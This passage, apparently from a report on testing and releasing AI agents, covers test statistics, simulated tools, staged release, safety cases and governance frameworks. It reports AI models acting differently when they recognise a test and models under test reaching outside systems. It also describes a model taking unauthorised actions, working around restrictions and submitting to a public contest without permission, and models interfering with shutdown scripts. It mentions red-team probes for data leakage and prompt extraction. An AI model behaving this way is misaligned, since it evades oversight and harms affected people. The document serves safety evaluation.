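In the best-known use of this reasoning, the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

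That is the easiest case, because it assumes the cars never cause a death. If they caused deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Testing can therefore measure how often common failures happen long before it can rule out the worst ones.

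A commercial fleet can cover these distances faster. Waymo figures cited by IIHS, a road-safety group funded by US insurers, add up to about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about seven years. But those cars were already carrying the public, and Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could prove before release. They conclude that test-driving alone can't provide that proof and that developers also need other methods.

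A company can run 30,000 simulated jobs in a sandbox, which seems to give software agents an advantage here, but repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent. A thousand runs of the same refund request show only how much the agent's behaviour varies on that request, so the company still wouldn't know how the agent handles a customer who writes in another language or has two accounts.

In Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection test of auto mode, no attack succeeded in ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If all 720 runs of one model were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4%. If all ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 72 observations, and the limit would be about 4%.

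The truth probably lies between these. Statisticians estimate how many independent runs a test is worth by dividing the number of runs by

1 + (k − 1) × ρ,

where k is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon imply a ρ of about two thirds, if it solves the mixed tasks half the time. With that value, the 720 runs are worth about 103, and the limit is roughly 3%. The correlation for a rare failure could be quite different, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why 720 new scenarios would be far better evidence than ten runs of 72.

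Different scenarios can also be related. METR's suite has roughly 230 tasks from only about 80 families (METR, 2026), and an agent that can do one task in a family can probably do others in it.

Like KnowNo's guarantee, the 3/n limit holds only for situations that resemble the test, so 30,000 error-free runs on last year's invoices provide little evidence of how an agent would handle a new currency or a forged invoice.

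## How should such a system be tested and released?

A company has to test its agent in situations like those it will work in. The agent's mistakes in these tests shouldn't cost anyone money. Other mistakes will appear only in real use, so the company also has to release the agent in a way that keeps them small.

### Simulated tools

Testers usually replace an agent's tools with imitations that accept the same calls but change nothing outside the test. AgentDojo and τ-bench do this with ordinary software, such as a small airline database that follows fixed rules. Every run starts from the same state, and a program can check the outcome. But somebody has to write each tool, so the tests cover only the situations the writers thought of.

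ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to simulate the tools' responses instead. A tester can describe a bank-transfer tool in a paragraph, and the model can generate awkward situations, such as two suppliers with nearly identical names. Another model evaluates whether the agent did anything dangerous. But the simulated bank may accept a transfer that a real bank would reject, so a person has to check whether each failure could really happen.

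Simulated customers raise a similar problem, because they may be more patient and precise than real ones. In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, both the agent and the simulated customer have tools. To fix a phone, for example, the agent has to talk the customer through changing the settings. This tests whether an agent can work with someone whose actions it doesn't control.

IMDA advises testing the whole workflow as well as the final result. An invoice agent might pay the right supplier the right amount but skip a required approval, and a test that checked only the bank balance would count that as a success.

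### Faults and forbidden actions

Testers can also break the tools on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. Rabanser and colleagues' faults were mostly ones that a retry would fix. Harder faults for an invoice agent would include these:

- The bank makes a payment but its reply never arrives. Does the agent pay again?
- The currency service returns a believable but wrong exchange rate. Does the agent notice?
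- The automated reviewer goes offline. Does the harness block the next risky action or let it through?

The last of these tests the safeguards, which a well-behaved agent may never trigger. If the agent never tries to delete a supplier record, its clean runs are no evidence that the database would block the deletion. A tester should therefore log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete a dummy record. PocketOS didn't know that its token for web domains could delete a storage volume, and trying to delete a spare volume with that token would have revealed this.

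Limits on what an agent may reveal take more patience to test. In a case that IMDA published, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, would reveal data to employees who weren't entitled to it. Testers logged in as a user with access only to property data, then gradually steered the conversation towards a hotel's quarterly revenue. They also gave the agent partly correct guesses about its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them. Finally, they compared its answers with those an authorised user received, because a tester can't otherwise tell a leaked revenue figure from an invented one.

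A refused deletion is strong evidence that the command is blocked for that account. The system might still get the same result another way, such as by running a script, so testers have to try other routes separately.

### Replaying past use

People write tests for the problems they already expect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation, which starts from what users have actually asked:

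1. Take recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and count the familiar kinds.
5. After release, count again in real use and compare the result with the forecast.

Step 5 is valuable because it can show that the forecast was wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. They fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

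When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before, were right in 7. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been 15 in 100,000.

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than a forecast of no change, although it was closer in 11 of 20 categories. The no-change forecast was usually closer in the 9 categories where the rate moved by less than a factor of 1.5. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed more, and these larger changes are the ones a designer most needs to know about.

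The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

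This matters even more for agents, because one run can depend on hundreds of tool calls. Replaying those calls on live systems could resend old emails, so OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. It used 120,000 of its employees' runs with GPT-5.4 to simulate the release of a coding agent built on GPT-5.5. The simulating model received the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some services. A model used to tell real runs from simulated ones was fooled 11.6% of the time without this extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, about the same as guessing.

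The simulation is probably least accurate, however, when a new model tries something no earlier model did, because there is no recorded response to copy. New kinds of failure are likely to involve such actions. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Past requests may not resemble future ones either, because people give a more capable agent harder jobs.

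### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, as Fable 5.2 seemed to when peralice's prompt mentioned a benchmark. Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. The model labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional tests as tests.

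These figures measure only what the model reports when asked. It might still respond to a clue that it doesn't report, and an agent working with simulated tools may encounter more clues than a chatbot does. A tool that answers instantly or an inbox with only three emails could reveal the test. A company can make its tests more realistic and search the agent's reasoning for mentions of being tested, but it can't be sure that a well-behaved agent hasn't detected the test.

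### A test environment is a deployment

In July 2026, AI models under test reached systems outside their test environments. The lesson for designers is that testing an agent is a form of deployment, because the agent runs real commands on real computers. Those commands are harmless only while the test environment contains them.

The agent's limits, monitoring and stop mechanism should be ready before the first test. Test credentials shouldn't work on live systems, and somebody with authority to stop a run should watch for signs that the agent has reached systems outside the test environment. IMDA recommends realistic test environments but warns against giving agents early access to tools that affect the real world.

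A test may need stronger containment than ordinary use does. Testers know less about a new model than they will later, they give it tempting or hostile tasks, and they sometimes turn off its safeguards to see what it will attempt.

### Releasing in stages

After simulation, a company can give the agent real work in stages. For an invoice agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to go back |
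|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Works with imitation tools | It handles normal and faulty cases, and every forbidden action fails | A limit that doesn't hold |
| Shadow running | Proposes payments for real invoices, but an employee makes them | Few proposals are wrong, and none would have caused serious loss | A serious error that nobody can explain |
| Limited release | Pays familiar suppliers up to $500 | Errors stay below an agreed rate, and staff have practised stopping the agent and recovering a payment | Any severe error, or a smaller one that went unnoticed for a week |
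| Expansion | Takes on larger payments, then new suppliers | The same evidence, collected separately for each new kind of payment | The same reasons, applied to the newest kind first |

Shadow running uses today's invoices, so it can include a fraud or a new format that no replay would contain. Suppose the agent and the employee disagree about 60 of 2,000 invoices, and a manager decides that the agent was wrong about 45 of them. The agent's known error rate is then 2.25%. The true rate could be higher, because the agent and the employee may both have accepted the same forgery. Shadow running also doesn't test how the agent handles the results of its own choices. If the agent would have emailed a supplier with a question, it gets no answer, so the rest of that job remains untested.

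A limited release exposes fewer people to a fault, but the fault takes longer to appear. Suppose a new version mishandles one job in 1,000, the company runs 10,000 jobs a day, and staff need three days to notice a fault and stop the agent. With a full release, about 30 jobs go wrong in those three days. If only 1% of jobs go to the new version, the first failure takes about ten days to appear, and there is only about a one-in-four chance of another in the three days before staff stop the agent. A one-week trial on 1% of jobs would have an even chance of showing no failures.

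IMDA suggests limiting who can use a newly released agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, applied all three limits to coding agents in October 2025. Only its own employees could use them, only on lower-risk systems, and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and a list of approved connections, and had testers attack these safeguards. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies, and then to contractors. IMDA describes the controls that GovTech prepared for each phase, but gives no error rate that the agents had to meet.

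The company should expand one limit at a time, or it won't know which change caused a new problem. It should also keep the previous model, instructions and tool settings together and ready to run, so that it can roll back. Rolling back stops the new version from making more mistakes, but somebody still has to fix the ones it has already made.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had to move back a stage with its long-running model. It first gave some staff monitored access, but the model took actions its users hadn't authorised and worked around restrictions, in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It also improved the model's training, added a monitor that follows the whole run, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It replayed some of the incidents, found that the new safeguards did better, and restored limited access. The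 safeguards interrupted too often at first, and OpenAI has since reduced the unnecessary interruptions.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must combine testing with limited, monitored use. Its account supports the weaker claim that real use revealed failures the existing tests had missed, and that monitoring let OpenAI respond before more people had access. But OpenAI acknowledges that tests designed for shorter runs may miss such behaviour. Longer tests might have found some of it earlier, and one of the incidents did happen during an internal evaluation.

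The evidence that the repairs worked is limited too. OpenAI replayed a small set of incidents, and it had designed the safeguards with those incidents in mind. It could have held back some incidents for the final test, as Apollo Research did with its attacks on auto mode. OpenAI also notes that a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so testers would need to replay each incident many times, with and without the safeguards, to tell whether an improvement was due to chance. OpenAI reports that better results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it doesn't say how many runs this covers.

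A more basic objection is that testing through deployment exposes people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI limited who could give the model tasks, but not whom the model's actions could reach. The model made a submission to the public contest without permission, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one produced by another company's agent. The harm in this case was slight, but if the model had published customer records instead, closing the submission would have done just as little to recall them.

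OpenAI's best reply is that a wider release would have exposed more people to the same failures. That is a good reason to start small, but not to skip tests the company could have run first. A limited release is much easier to justify if the company also limits what the agent can do, so that the agent's mistakes mostly affect people who have agreed to the trial.

### Safety cases

Developers of driverless cars faced these problems earlier, and many now organise their evidence in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for building such arguments. It covers products that operate without human supervision and doesn't prescribe specific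 technologies. Developers assess their own compliance, and independent assessors check it.

An invoice agent's safety case might begin with the claim that the agent can't lose more than $5,000 in a day. The argument would be that the bank caps the agent's daily payments at that amount and that the agent has no other way to move money. The evidence would be a larger test payment that the bank refused, and a list of the agent's credentials with the results of trying to misuse each one. Writing this down makes gaps easier to find. A critic might ask whether the agent could still commit the company to a contract.

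The weakness is that the developer who writes the argument usually also wants to release the product. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases a major software update or starts operating in a new area or with a new vehicle. Internal committees oversee the decision. Waymo (2025) also reports an outside audit of its safety case programme.

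California now requires a safety case as part of a staged release. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test cars with a safety driver and then without one, for at least 50,000 miles in each phase, before applying to offer a commercial service. At the human injury-crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison, 3.77 per million miles, about 83% of average human drivers would cover 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Testing over that distance can therefore reveal common faults, but the safety case has to provide most of the evidence about serious crashes.

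### Waymo's crash record

Once cars are in wide use, their crashes can show whether the safety case was right. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and publishes this comparison:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
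| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human crash rates come from police records in the same areas, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, its cars' injury crash rate would still be roughly three quarters lower than the human rate. The method follows peer-reviewed work, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and outsiders can download the data.

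An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the crashes that people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

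This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average human drivers would have on the same streets. It doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths, since it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. The figures combine many versions of the software, so they can't show whether the latest update is safe.

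They also leave out freeways. California banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several entered an active construction zone, as Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. It can keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before freeway service resumes. Rolling back only freeway driving let the rest of the service continue. The ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

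A repair needs monitoring as much as a new release does. Waymo reported in November 2025 that it had finished updating its cars to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. A year later, NHTSA began reviewing whether that update was adequate. Most of the incidents that prompted the review happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

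### What carries over to software agents

Software developers can adopt the safety case, the staged permissions and the habit of comparing forecasts with results. The crash comparison is harder to copy. Driving can be measured in miles, and decades of police records show how often people crash. No comparable records show how often employees pay the wrong supplier, so a company has to measure its own staff's error rate before it can claim that an agent does better. It also has to count every job the agent does, because it can't calculate an error rate from a list of incidents alone. For the same reason, IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for companies that didn't publish their mileage.

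Agents also change faster than companies can gather evidence about them. To show with 95% confidence that an agent pays the wrong supplier less than once in 1,000 invoices, a company needs about 3,000 invoices handled without that mistake. At 50 invoices a day, that takes 60 days. If the company switches models every two months, the evidence is out of date about as soon as it is complete. Waymo can combine years of driving to estimate its overall effect, but an older model's record is weak evidence about its replacement, which may behave quite differently.

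A safety case for an agent should therefore rely as much as possible on things that stay the same when the model changes. The bank's $5,000 cap works with any model, so that part of the case still holds unless the new model comes with new tools or credentials. The error rate depends on the model, so the company has to measure it again. Replaying the last 3,000 invoices with the new model might take an afternoon instead of 60 days, and a short shadow run could then check the replay's forecast against current work.

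The company also has to know when something has changed. If it rents a model under a name that always points to the latest version, the developer could replace the model overnight, and the new one would go into use without passing through any stage of the company's plan. Choosing a fixed version avoids this as long as the developer keeps that version available.

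## What do the published design frameworks require, and who follows them?

A company that rents its model from a developer can test and limit the model but usually can't retrain it, so the two companies share responsibility for the finished agent. Since 2023, companies, governments and researchers have published frameworks for what developers and the companies that rent their models should each do. Most of these frameworks are voluntary.

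### OpenAI's seven practices

In OpenAI's white paper of December 2023, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, judged against practices that everyone has agreed on in advance. They imagine an assistant that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, and the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let it spend money, and the airline could have checked that a person wanted the ticket. Since any of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others.

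The published frameworks divide the work among three parties. The model developer trains the model, the system deployer builds the product around it, and the user starts the agent and gives it a goal. A company can have two of these roles or share one with another company.

| Practice | What it involves | Who mainly acts |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the agent suits the task | Test subtasks separately, then the whole job in realistic conditions | Deployer or user |
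| Limit actions and require approval | Block some actions, ask before costly ones, and pause long runs until a person renews them | Deployer, though the developer and user can add limits |
| Set careful defaults | Have the agent assume, for example, that users don't want to spend money, and ask when unsure | Developer and deployer |
| Make the agent's activity visible | Give the user a record of its actions and reasoning | Deployer |
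| Monitor automatically | Have a second AI system review the first | Deployer or user |
| Make agents traceable | Give each agent an identifier linked to an accountable person | Unsettled, though outside services could demand one before a risky transaction |
| Keep the agent stoppable | Let the user end one type of action or the whole run | Deployer, with the data centre as a backup |

Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that none of the listed practices covers how to stop attackers from hijacking an agent. This is a large gap, because engineers now design many systems around the threat of prompt injection.

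The paper also lists open questions, and engineers have since answered some of them. One was how to evaluate whether human oversight is meaningful. Anthropic's planted-command experiment provided a way to test this, and ordinary permission prompts performed poorly. Shavit and colleagues also worried that text that hijacks an agent could hijack a monitor that reads it. Claude Code's auto mode reduces this risk by withholding tool output from the monitor.

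Other questions are still open. Developers now publish miss rates for their automated reviewers, but these don't show how often an agent and a similar reviewing model make the same mistake. Shavit and colleagues asked how to test a sandbox without risking a real escape, and in July 2026 models under test did reach outside systems. They also asked when users become responsible for harm caused by using an agent in an unintended way.

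They gave a particularly accurate warning about a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails in 1% of cases, with a few employees to handle the failures. If a single fault stops every copy of the chatbot, those employees can't keep up. Waymo had a milder version of this problem when San Francisco's traffic lights failed and its cars all sent confirmation requests at once.

### Singapore's framework

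IMDA wrote its framework for companies that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Version 1.5, from 20 May 2026, covers four areas:

- **Risk:** decide whether the task suits an agent, then limit the agent's tools, access and freedom.
- **Accountability:** name who is responsible for what, and make sure human oversight works.
- **Technical controls:** build in safeguards, test the agent, release it gradually and monitor it.
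- **Users:** tell people what the agent can do and what data it can access, and keep up the skills they would need if it failed.

IMDA also prefers enforced limits to prompts for procedures and approvals. If an agent must work in a fixed order, IMDA says the company should build that order into the workflow. IMDA's case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, likewise advises against relying on a prompt alone to require human approval, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

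IMDA recommends human checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour (such as a delivery route twice as long as the median) and anything the user has chosen to approve. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the company can require reviewers to justify their decision in writing. If no reviewer is reachable, the system should block the action.

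Version 1.5 also recommends that companies check whether reviewers are doing their job by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's action (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate or very quick responses may mean that reviewers are approving actions without reading them.

The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If an agent makes mistakes in 4% of its requests, and reviewers reject half of those requests and nothing else, the override rate is 2%. The rate is still 2% if the agent improves until only 2% of its requests are wrong and reviewers catch every mistake. A company can tell these situations apart by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Very short response times are easier to interpret, since nobody can read a contract in three seconds, but a long response time may only mean that the reviewer was away.

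IMDA made other changes to its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework now covers risks that arise when several agents interact, and it counts dependence on an outside supplier as a risk factor. It also recommends a formal review of changes, because a small change to one agent can disrupt others connected to it.

The framework's case studies show how companies apply such advice, but they aren't audits. In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission for a shell command can be permanent within a project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, which should help users who would otherwise see only a line of code. IMDA gives no figures on whether users catch dangerous commands more often as a result.

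Another case, the blockchain company Stability Solutions, fits the framework less well. It runs 26 internal agents around the clock and gives the system access to as much information as possible so that it can coordinate teams. This is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege, which IMDA recommends in the same document. The company is stricter with its one public-facing agent, which has access to limited data and receives outsiders' messages only after an employee has checked them. But an internal agent may also read text from an attacker, for instance in a supplier's email.

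### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under its principle on human oversight, people make decisions at defined points, and developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

The Consensus also assigns responsibility for oversight. Developers build ways for the agent to pause and ask for help, and use the agent's record to decide when it needs fewer approvals. Deployers choose a combination of approvals, live monitoring and later review that suits their setting. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them keeps the oversight consistent. The principle doesn't specify what error rate or number of successful runs would justify fewer approvals.

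When several organisations recommend or adopt the same practice, the Consensus treats this as a sign of convergence. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they influence one another. IMDA staff helped write the Consensus, which cites both IMDA's framework and OpenAI's white paper. Its contributors describe their findings as exploratory and say the findings don't cover agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goal.

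### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The system's provider must build in the necessary measures where feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to take. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

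These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. For high-risk AI built into other products, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

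Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. An agent that shortlists job applicants in the EU will probably count as high-risk, but an ordinary invoice agent probably won't, because paying suppliers isn't one of the listed uses.

An agent could comply with Article 14 while working alone within limits, with people monitoring it, because the article doesn't require a person to approve every action. The duties to stop the system and reverse its output are harder to meet when an agent works quickly. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects 5,000 applicants in ten minutes and emails them all. A manager who notices a mistake an hour later is too late to stop it. The manager can reverse the decisions, but some applicants may already have accepted other jobs. Effective oversight of such an agent has to come earlier. For example, the company could test the agent on past applications and hold the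 emails until someone has checked a sample.

The article sets no minimum for how quickly people must intervene or what share of errors they must catch. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) argues that the AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, set out principles without examining specific technical measures. The paper's own framework, developed with Singapore's Government Technology Agency, starts from what an agent can do, such as run code or make payments. It links each ability to specific risks, and each risk to controls graded by importance. The paper suggests that organisations list only risks supported by research or real cases. That is a sensible way to keep the list short, but evidence that a risk exists doesn't show that the recommended control works.

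US standards for agents are at an earlier stage. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026 and asked companies how to secure agents. Microsoft replied that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, and Anthropic and Perplexity warned about approval fatigue. A cybersecurity centre at NIST is working on how agents should prove their identity and permissions. NIST isn't a regulator, so companies will have to follow its standards only if a law or contract requires it.

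### Who follows the advice?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the information found in public documents on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. The agents include chat assistants, browser agents and platforms for businesses to build their own agents.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documents a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Runs autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
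| Documents a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Discloses no internal safety results | 25 |
| Has no public information on third-party testing | 23 |

The four agents without a documented way to stop them are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A company using one of these might have to halt its payroll agent to stop its invoice agent.

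Developers don't reliably provide more evidence of safety for the most autonomous agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers disclose safety tests of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many of the others run on models that the model's developer has tested, but those tests can't show how an agent behaves once another company adds tools and permissions.

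The index measures what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. Staufer and colleagues didn't test any of the products, and only four developers gave substantive comments. An agent may have an undocumented stop button, or its documented one may not work. The data are also almost a year old, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much more about their automated reviewers.

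Audits provide much less evidence. HubSpot commissioned an outside security test of Breeze but published neither the method nor the results. Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs tested how well Claude Code's auto mode handled attacks, not whether Anthropic follows any of these frameworks. In a useful audit, the auditor would stop a running agent, check that its sub-agents had stopped too, and then attempt forbidden actions with the agent's credentials.

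### Where the frameworks agree and conflict

The frameworks agree on most of the main recommendations, but the evidence for those recommendations varies.

| Recommendation | Who makes it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce limits in software, not only in prompts | IMDA, the Consensus | Good evidence: enforced limits stopped attacks in several tests, though agents also completed less work |
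| Ask people mainly about consequential actions | Shavit and colleagues, IMDA, the Consensus | Good evidence that people miss dangers among constant prompts, but little that they catch more when prompts are rare |
| Keep the stop mechanism out of the agent's control | Shavit and colleagues, IMDA, the Consensus | Some evidence: in tests, some models interfered with a shutdown script |
| Give each agent a traceable identity | Shavit and colleagues, IMDA, the Consensus | Mostly judgement, based on long-standing security practice |
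| Relax approvals as the agent proves reliable | The Consensus | Mostly judgement: there is no agreed threshold for reliability |
| Track override rates and response times | IMDA | Judgement: IMDA cites no test of whether these figures reveal careless review |

The frameworks conflict most over irreversible actions. IMDA includes payments and outgoing messages among the actions that should have a human checkpoint, whereas under the Consensus an agent could earn permission to take some of them alone. Applied literally, IMDA's list would require a person to approve every supplier payment, which risks approval fatigue. Elsewhere, IMDA describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. That is more practical, provided the company also caps the total, so that many small payments can't add up to a large loss.

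The advice on supervision also varies. IMDA's OpenClaw case study warns against leaving the agent unsupervised for extended periods, but Anthropic made auto mode the default partly to let users do this. The warning makes sense for OpenClaw, which launched with few security controls, but is less convincing for an agent in a tight sandbox with no valuable credentials.

The sources also disagree about who should see the agent's reasoning. Shavit and colleagues suggest showing it to both the user and the monitor, though they warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer. A designer can combine these approaches by showing users the reasoning to help them find faults and basing the automated check on the agent's actions.

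### When several companies supply one agent

HubSpot's Breeze shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. Its customers build agents by filling in templates, and the platform selects an OpenAI model to run them. Actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. As Staufer and colleagues point out, HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and its customers can't inspect how the model works.

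Suppose a shop's agent emails a 90% discount to every customer. OpenAI's model may have misread the template, the shop may have written the template badly, and HubSpot's platform may have let the agent send the emails without approval. Each of the three could blame the other two, as in the cheesecake example.

Under IMDA's framework, the company deploying an agent remains accountable for what the agent does. Its contracts should settle who handles security, performance and data protection. It should also ask suppliers for narrowly scoped credentials and logs of the agent's tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, the company should choose another or give the agent less access. A small company probably can't negotiate special terms with a large AI developer, so limiting access may be its only practical option.

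Companies also need to divide responsibility internally. PwC Singapore's system for drafting internal reports has an owner who answers for its responsible use. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds the system and watches for model changes, and the people who use the drafts must check them first. Without this division, everyone might assume someone else was checking how a new model version affected the reports.

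Contracts help less when agents from different companies deal with each other. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In each successive situation, more of the necessary controls are beyond the deploying company's reach.

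For example, an invoice agent might negotiate payment dates with a supplier's agent. If both belong to the same company, that company can stop either one. In a shared marketplace, the company can stop its own agent but may need the marketplace operator to suspend the other. On the open internet, there may be no operator, so the company has to rely on limiting what its own agent can agree to.
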